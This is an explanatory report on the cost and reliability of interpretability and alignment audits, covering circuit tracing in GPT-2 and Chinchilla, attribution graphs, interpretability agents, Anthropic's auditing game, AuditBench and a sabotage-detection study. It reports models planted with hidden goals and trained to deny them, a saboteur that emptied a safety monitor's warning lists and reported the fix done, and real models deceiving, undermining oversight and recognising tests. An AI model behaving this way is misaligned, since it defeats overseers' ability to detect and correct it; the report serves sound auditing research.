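*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls this study the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

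GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends to a chosen later component with what that head would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" then fell sharply, the head was passing on information the task needs. They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56.

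The researchers first found name mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers and found four that steer them away from the repeated name and toward the other one. Earlier in the model, they found the heads that detect the repetition. Each group needed its own experiments. For example, to confirm that name movers copy names, the researchers simulated each head's output for one name at a time. That name was among the top five predictions over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

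The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference. But it failed their hardest test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results. In the worst case they found, the two preferences differed by 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference.

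Part of the difficulty is that the model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, other heads took over and the preference fell by only 5 percent. An auditor who disabled the circuit behind an unwanted behaviour could find the behaviour still there. The researchers also couldn't explain why the four steering heads attend where they do or what the MLPs contribute, and they skipped some checks for lack of time.

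The explanation did predict a weakness. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so when the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

Averages can also hide cases in which the model doesn't do the task. The LessWrong post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one family of the original templates and found that it fails for some of the names, including "Lisa".

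### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text. They couldn't study this in the 7-billion-weight version because it chose the right letter only 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing, and the right text 32 percent of the time. The 70-billion-weight version chose the right letter 68 percent of the time and the right text 65 percent of the time.

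Some of the work scaled easily. A model's final scores are close to a sum of its components' contributions, so one run per prompt gives the direct effect of every head and MLP. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 components accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. Copying the activations of those 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance.

Explaining the components was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and raise its score. The researchers suspected that these heads pick out the letter as "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the answer labels. The explanation held when they changed the punctuation. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the explanation recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers, the model did badly and these heads seemed to contribute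 nothing.

The 45 components are only the final part of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues give some evidence about the heads that feed into them and say the rest is undiscovered. They also can't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when the team measured their total effects. Lieberum did most of the experiments, while others had to redesign much of the code, which they had first written for small models. The team calls manual analysis "very labor intensive" and recommends automating as much of it as possible.

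### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a faster method, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's MLPs. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the next token, and draws the result as an attribution graph. A researcher then reads the texts that activate the features, groups related features and simplifies the graph into a diagram.

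Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

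Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, although tests like the Sacramento one can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. If the other graphs take as long to read, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours, or $400 to $800 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, before any tests.

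Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. It also includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Each graph explains only one step of output, such as the word "Austin", so an auditor would need many graphs to explain a long answer.

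The researchers warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. Suppose a graph would reveal a dangerous mechanism a quarter of the time. That is the general success rate, and it may be too optimistic for a mechanism that nobody expects. If there is a 10 percent chance before the audit that the model has such a mechanism, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7 percent.

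### Model size and the number of behaviours

The work that grows with model size is mostly computing and engineering. It includes adapting the code, as the Chinchilla team did, and running tests on more components. Memory also limits the choice of methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with six circuit-finding algorithms, compares them on GPT-2 Small because that is the only scale at which all six fit comfortably in memory.

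The cost of training a replacement model rises quickly with the number of layers, because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. With 131,072 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would have about 444 billion parameters, 11 times as many as the wide dictionaries. By the same rules of thumb, training it would cost about $50,000, although skipping inactive features could reduce that. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, so an auditor wouldn't have to write the software.

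People do most of the work that grows with the number of behaviours. Someone has to choose each behaviour, write prompts that elicit it and contrasting prompts that don't, propose what the components do, and test the proposals. The choice of prompts can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task in which the model has to name a year later than a given one. The circuit that researchers find can change substantially depending on whether the year in the contrasting prompts ends in "00" or "01".

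The same review describes a way to avoid contrasting prompts by calculating how information flows through the network in a single run. On the indirect object task, this took about 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for testing the components one at a time.

Automatic searches can also find many of the parts that people found. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an algorithm that recovered nine heads in GPT-2 Small. All nine belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and together they are enough to do the task. But finding the heads doesn't explain what each one does. Haklay and colleagues tried to automate that step.

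### An agent that designs experiments

Interpretability agents for other components came earlier. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND, a benchmark that tests whether automated methods can describe functions whose correct descriptions are known. Rott Shaham and colleagues then built MAIA, an agent that designs and runs its own experiments on components of image models.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the task of explaining circuits to Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent receives 20 prompts that show a behaviour, along with the list of components in the circuit, and studies one component at a time. It can use four tools:

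- The logit lens translates a component's output into the tokens it favours.
- Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt and measures how the model's predictions change.
- A token list gives the position of every token, so that the agent can aim its experiments at the right place.

The agent starts with logit-lens results and attention patterns for ten of the prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and chooses experiments to tell them apart. For the indirect object task, it tested whether a head behaved the same way when one person talked to another instead of giving something, and when the sentence was about a company and a client. When the agent stops requesting experiments, it writes a short description of the component with the main evidence.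 Claude then groups the components by their descriptions, without running more experiments.

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, ranging from an 8-head circuit that completes acronyms in GPT-2 Small to a 64-head circuit in Llama 7B that tracks which object is in which box. They ran it three times on each circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. GPT-5, as judge, then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the explanations in the circuit's original paper.

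The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but not consistently. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in a single pass, it did about as well as the agent. Extra rounds also brought little clear benefit for FeatureExplainer, the agent that labels single features.

Suppose the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in each round. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, it would cost about $2 per component, against about 45 cents for a single pass of the same size. The six circuits have 24 components on average. Explaining 100 behaviours of Gemma 2 9B with circuits of that size, running the agent three times on each, would cost about $14,000. If a person spent one working day per behaviour writing prompts and reading the results, that labour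 would cost $80,000. A person or an algorithm would also have to find the circuits first, because Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the components.

### Why agreement with published answers is weak evidence

Haklay and colleagues conclude that scores based on published explanations can mislead, partly because those explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of them. An agent that described this head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published description.

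Some components don't have a single correct label. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which automates both finding a circuit and assigning roles to its components, placed two heads in different categories. But earlier work had found that each head could play either of two roles, depending on how the researchers intervened.

The judge also has few answers to choose from, because the six papers sort their components into two to seven groups. For the circuit that compares years, which has two groups, a random choice would be right half the time. Claude could also guess plausible answers from the task alone. For the box-tracking task, it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without running any experiments.

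Claude already knew the indirect object circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the circuit from memory, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. An auditor who read only the agent's work would probably not have noticed that Claude knew the circuit, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers despite knowing the published ones.

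To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results by mixing in a scrambled copy:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha\cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

If Claude were only reciting from memory, its accuracy would not depend on $\alpha$. But accuracy fell substantially for both the agent and the single pass once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory can't explain the whole score. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, and the test doesn't show whether Claude recovered the pattern from the noisy results or filled the gaps from memory.

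New models make this problem worse, because each is likely to have been trained on more of the published circuits than the last. An audited model's circuits aren't in any paper, so an agent can't have memorized them, and its score on famous circuits could overstate how well it would do in an audit.

### A test that needs no human answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. A head has two parts that researchers can swap separately. One (KQ) determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other (OV) determines what it writes to the residual stream. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the weights of one part at a time and measure how much the next-token predictions change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two probability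 distributions differ. The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The researchers then check whether heads the agent grouped together are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. A grouping's score is the average over all heads. The table gives the scores for five of the six circuits.

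| Circuit | Heads | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
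| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking, Llama 7B | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but, on average, less coherent than the experts'. They are furthest behind on box tracking, the task with the largest circuit and model, where even the agent's best run scored below zero. An auditor of a current model would face circuits more like this one than like the acronym circuit, although one example doesn't establish a trend. The experts' groups scored only 0.02 on coloured objects, so either that published grouping is poor or the test doesn't measure something the experts saw.

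In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher on the swap test also tended to agree more with the experts. The exception was the indirect object circuit in Pythia-160M, which also contains the doubtful previous-token head.

Results vary a good deal between runs, so an auditor can use the test to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs without asking an expert. But each of the best runs in the table was chosen from 15 groupings, and with only eight heads a high score could partly be luck.

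The swap test measures only whether the groups are coherent. If an agent grouped all the name movers together but described them as punctuation heads, it would score as well as if it had described them correctly. To test the description, an auditor would still need to use it to predict what happens on new prompts and check the predictions. The test would also need changes for Gemma 2 9B, because its heads share some of the weights that the test swaps.

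### How errors build up along a circuit

An explanation of a circuit is a chain of claims, and an auditor who uses it to predict the model's behaviour may need all of them to be right. If an explanation has ten claims, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require each claim to be right about 99 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. With one claim per head, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that the whole explanation is right would be about 6 percent.

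If errors tend to occur together, the whole chain is more likely to be right. The chance could be as high as 90 percent if one misreading of the task caused all the mistakes. Some mistakes also matter less than others. Confusing two kinds of head that both detect the repeated name would hardly change a prediction about which name the model outputs.

The most direct remedy is to check each step before starting the next. If checks caught half the errors and the agent corrected them, each step would be right 95 percent of the time and the whole chain 60 percent of the time. If they caught nine in ten, the chain would be right about 90 percent of the time. Activation patching can do much of this checking cheaply, as long as the model that wrote the explanation doesn't also choose all the test prompts, as with labels.

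Testing only the finished circuit takes even less work, but it can't replace the intermediate checks. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its preference for the correct name was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away, so an auditor using only that test would have chosen the circuit with known parts missing.

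## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor with labels, readers and circuit diagrams still has to find the few of these that matter. Behaviour that the model conceals is the hardest to find, because asking the model about it doesn't help. Tests on models with planted behaviours give a measured detection rate for such searches, replacing the 80 percent assumed earlier for labels.

### The auditing game

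In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an auditing game, a test that later researchers have widely copied. Four teams of people investigated a model without knowing its goal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as exploiting systematic biases in reward models while hiding that it does so.

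A reward model is a network used in training to predict how human raters would score an answer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a chat model can learn to write what the reward model overrates instead of what people like. The planted goal came from invented documents in the model's training data that described about fifty such biases. Boyer's reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), give two examples: a preference for recipes that use chocolate and a penalty for advice to see a doctor.

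A tester might notice chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong and record it as a quirk, but the teams had to work out what connected the quirks. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark study. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) attributes the discovery to teams inspecting which of the autoencoders' features activated.

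Anthropic's researchers replaced the human teams with language models because games played by people are a poor way to compare methods. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, auditors vary in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. The researchers also said that people can't keep up with the growing number of models to audit.

### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic published three auditing agents in July 2025. The first, called the investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning (semantic search), and use interpretability tools. In Anthropic's example, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

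According to Boyer, the investigator found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs, and each run took three to eight hours. Its main fault was sticking to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. That agent, which according to Boyer's notes started from ten randomly chosen reports, succeeded 42 percent of the time.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Boyer reads the results as showing that the agent needed at least one of the two. This fits the way the researchers planted the goal, through a set of documents, because an agent could find either the documents themselves or the features they had produced in the model. Anthropic warns that the results may not be representative because it developed the agent on the same model it used for testing.

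The second agent builds evaluations. Given a description of a behaviour, such as excessive agreement with the user, it writes prompts and a scoring method to measure how often a model shows it. In 88 percent of runs, the evaluation could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. According to Boyer, the failures concerned self-promotion, hard-coded answers to software tests, and deliberately poor research work. Other common faults were unrealistic prompts, too many metrics and samples that were too small. This agent can't discover unknown behaviours, because someone has to name the behaviour first. But an auditor can rerun its evaluations on the next model without retraining anything, whereas a dictionary has to be retrained.

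The third agent, a red-teamer, looks for bad behaviour of any kind. It starts from a list of short instructions, called seeds, each describing a situation to try. Boyer reports 255 seeds with two conversations each, from which a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. The agent brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, the highest detection rate of the three agents. Its test was also the easiest, because the researchers planted the behaviours through written instructions instead of training, and the agent sometimes found a behaviour through those instructions. Someone also has to read the 60 conversations, which would take ten hours and cost $1,000 at the ten minutes each and $100 an hour assumed earlier.

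*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that reading matters. The researchers trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless variants. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem solved. The researchers then ran a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit, using an internal version of the red-teaming agent from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right.

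Without Bowman, the agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent's notes on single transcripts were nearly always correct, but averaging over thousands of them hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3, the average is only 0.06 higher than if they all scored 3. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and a program could at least sort them by score.

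### AuditBench

Researchers can't tell which tools work in general by testing them on one model with a planted behaviour, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56, fine-tuning each one from Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

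The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, partly by writing the opening words of the model's reply, and another language model rewrote each confession into a harmless answer. Half of the models were trained only on the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half were also given the original confessions as examples to avoid, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the confession rate on test prompts fell after KTO from about 51 percent to about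 2 percent for models trained on documents, and from about 9 percent to 1 percent for models trained on demonstrations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the investigator in these tests. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten candidate behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers made 16 runs for each model and each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

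The extra tools were of three types:

- Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. The agent can write the start of a reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion).
- Scaffolded tools do the same things in bulk. Another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results at once.
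- White-box tools use the model's internals. They include sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which push the activations in a chosen direction.

The scaffolded tools did best, with success rates of 58.0 percent for text completion, 53.2 percent for user sampling and 51.6 percent for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. The tools' effect also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model (see table).

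| Planting method | Training against confession | White-box tools, average change from plain chat | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | SFT | About zero | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above plain chat |

Steering the model towards honesty pulled down the average for white-box tools. It lowered overall success to 22.3 percent, because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged about 38 or 39 percent, roughly three points above plain chat. Activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions worked best of these. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

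These success rates count a run as successful even though it normally includes nine wrong guesses, so at 58 percent success only about one guess in 17 is right. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks, since the researchers didn't remove the ones Llama already had. An auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to test every guess.

### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They gave one tool's output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Separately, they had a judge decide whether each piece of output pointed to the true behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

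The agent struggles partly because it neglects or misuses good tools. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where this was available. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often wrote openings the model would have produced anyway. Scaffolding helps mostly by taking these decisions away from the agent.

A tool can also distract the agent from a search that was working. When the agent was given summaries of Petri's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. With the summaries, it found the animal-welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 using plain chat. The summaries helped with a model that gives in to users who are wrong. The agent found that behaviour in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

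An agent can also find relevant evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model hard-codes the expected answers when it can't solve a programming problem. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to that behaviour, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and coding. A better label would not have changed that. Fixing the label errors described earlier is necessary for this kind of search, but the agent also has to be able to infer the behaviour from a correct label.

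### Whether looking inside earns its price

Interpretability tools were key in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but prompting did best in AuditBench. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what each study compared. In the auditing game, the agent needed something more than conversation. AuditBench found a similar pattern for the models most like the one in that game, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, white-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. But AuditBench also tested scaffolded prompting, which did far better than either conversation alone or white-box tools.

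The white-box tools in AuditBench were fairly limited. The sparse autoencoder covered one layer, and the agent couldn't choose the text but received the features active on 50 fixed prompts, after two rounds of filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool's output is packaged may matter less as agents become more capable. However, the 2025 result rests on a single model that Anthropic had also used to develop the agent, so AuditBench's 56 models are better evidence for a general ranking of tools.

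Prompting tools may not keep their lead either. Text completion works so well on document-trained models because they have learned to produce documents about their own behaviour. A model that developed a goal through ordinary training might not have learned any such text. On the models trained with demonstrations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, so neither approach solves the hardest cases in the benchmark.

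For the running example, Gemma 2 9B, checking an investigator's guesses could cost far more than generating them. Suppose the investigator reads two million tokens per run, mostly its own growing transcript. At Haiku 4.5's list prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a run costs about $2, and 16 runs cost $34. If a person then spends ten minutes on each of the 160 guesses, checking takes 27 hours and costs $2,700, though duplicates would reduce this.

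An activation oracle adds about $30, so it is worth using even for a gain of a few points. A wide dictionary for one layer, with labels checked by fuzzing and detection, adds about $1,800, which is hard to justify given AuditBench's results. Mapping all 42 layers would cost about $76,000, and AuditBench provides no evidence that the other 41 layers would help.

A tool that finds behaviours the others miss is more useful than its average success rate suggests. AuditBench gives little evidence that white-box tools do this. In one group of models, the agent found the model that opposes AI regulation in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with oracles. But it succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion. No white-box tool helped the agent find the model that praises Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent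 found that model in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

The best argument for looking inside a model is that it might recognise tests and behave well in all of them, in which case no number of prompts would expose it. AuditBench doesn't cover this case, because its models deny their behaviour but still show it in the right situation. The worry is realistic because audit conversations are easy to tell from real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how well Petri's transcripts passed for real use. The score rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent when they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Trained readers have already picked up signs that a model suspects a test, so an auditor could reasonably pay for them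 as a precaution, but their success rate against a model that is deliberately behaving well is unknown.

### What a clean report is worth

An audit that finds nothing lowers the estimated chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. The calculation is the same as for a clean result from labels, assuming that the audit never raises a false alarm. With a 10 percent prior chance and the 42 percent detection rate of Anthropic's combined investigators, the chance falls to $0.1 \times 0.58 / (0.1 \times 0.58 + 0.9)$, or about 6 percent. The table gives the result for other detection rates with the same prior.

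| Audit | Detection rate | Remaining chance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator run, auditing game | 13% | 8.8% |
| All tools on AuditBench's hardest models, average | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Plain chat, AuditBench | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Combined investigators, auditing game | 42% | 6.1% |
| Scaffolded text completion, AuditBench | 58% | 4.5% |
| Red-teaming agent, behaviours planted by instruction | 70% | 3.2% |

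An audit would need to detect 91 percent of hidden problems to bring the chance down to 1 percent, and none of these agents comes close to that rate on its own.

A weak audit can still be worth paying for. If a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden problem, an audit with a 42 percent detection rate has a 4.2 percent chance of finding one. If an undetected problem would cost the developer $10 million and finding it avoids the whole loss, the audit is worth $420,000, far more than the agents cost. The value comes from the chance of finding a problem, since a clean report lowers the developer's estimate that one exists by only four percentage points.

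Repeating a cheap audit can raise the detection rate, but the gain may be smaller than independent runs would give. If ten investigators each had an independent 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or 75 percent. A clean result from all ten would leave a 2.7 percent chance of a problem. Anthropic's combined agent reached only 42 percent, about what four independent runs would achieve.

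Some of the shortfall comes from the way the agent combined the reports. It had to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, and it may have rejected some right ones. It could also have pieced together clues from runs that failed, so the comparison with independent runs is only rough. The rest probably comes from runs missing the same things, as with repeated tests of a label, since they all used the same language model and tools.

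AuditBench shows that an agent can miss some hidden behaviours far more often than others. The plain agent found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in one of 16. If an agent found some behaviours 95 percent of the time and the rest 5 percent of the time, in proportions that gave the overall average of 35.5 percent, ten runs would find about 60 percent of the behaviours. If every behaviour had the same 35.5 percent chance of being found, ten runs would find 99 percent. When ten runs find nothing, an auditor who doesn't know which type of behaviour a model might have can't tell whether the model is safe or has a behaviour that is hard to find.

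Different tools should therefore be a better use of money than more runs of the same one. For the model that gives in to mistaken users, two runs of the plain agent would find the behaviour 46 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with a run that reads Petri's summaries would raise this to 74 percent, if the two runs fail independently.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of no false alarms. AuditBench included no harmless models and asked for ten guesses about every model, so its results can't show how often an agent would correctly report nothing. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models. Bowman cleared both, but gave each some chance of being a saboteur, and in a real audit would have followed up several warning signs. Two models are also far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but with a sample that small, the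 true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

All of these rates come from behaviours that researchers planted. If real problems are harder to find, a clean report is even weaker evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerged over a whole training run might be spread more thinly. Treutlein and colleagues similarly think that a more realistic saboteur might not make some of the incriminating statements their agent obtained.

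How a model was trained to have a hidden behaviour can affect how easily tools reveal it. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that showed the same planted behaviour equally strongly but had learned it in different ways. Activation oracles revealed it much better in some models than in others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent investigated models with planted biases in clinical questions. Models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about their gender bias through one interpretability tool (a correlation of −0.40), while models that were more accurate in their own domain revealed more about their race bias (+0.49). So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that better-made test models are always harder to read.

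*Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with naturally occurring ones. The usual reply is that a tool's failure on planted behaviours is still informative. In *Pando* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, a small decision tree over ten named fields. Agents saw ten decisions, with or without output from interpretability tools, and had to predict new ones. The researchers argue that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve a real audit. This argument is persuasive about failures, but it doesn't show that success rates such as 42 or 58 percent would hold for real problems, where they could be far too high.

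Other researchers defend the realism of particular test models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that its model has internalised its goal, so that it acts on the goal in situations outside its training, and that it withstands ordinary red-teaming. Both properties would matter in a real case, but they don't show that the goal is represented inside the model the way an unplanned one would be, and white-box tools depend on that representation.

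Agents have also found problems that nobody planted. Anthropic's Petri, run on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers had sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. These findings show that the method works on some real behaviours, but nobody knows how many others the agents missed.

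Testing agents on real behaviours that people have already found by other means partly avoids this problem. According to Boyer's notes, the 2025 investigator found that a production model would generate harmful content, but it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and taking too much initiative. An audit for hidden goals is meant to find behaviours like blackmail, so for subtle real problems the 13 percent from the auditing game may be closer to the truth than the 70 percent from the red-teaming test.

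## Fitting audits into a release schedule

An audit can influence a release only if it finishes before the release, and developers release models quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the rise is within the margin of error, so this count somewhat overstates the turnover.

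A laboratory has to audit its own models whether or not they take the lead. Epoch's data list at least five Anthropic releases in the first half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June. The gaps averaged 31 days, and two were only 12 days. The pace continued into November, when Zvi's *AI #195* listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

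The time available for an audit runs from the end of training to the release date. The gap between releases matters too, because a team that audits one model at a time will fall behind if its audits regularly take longer than that.

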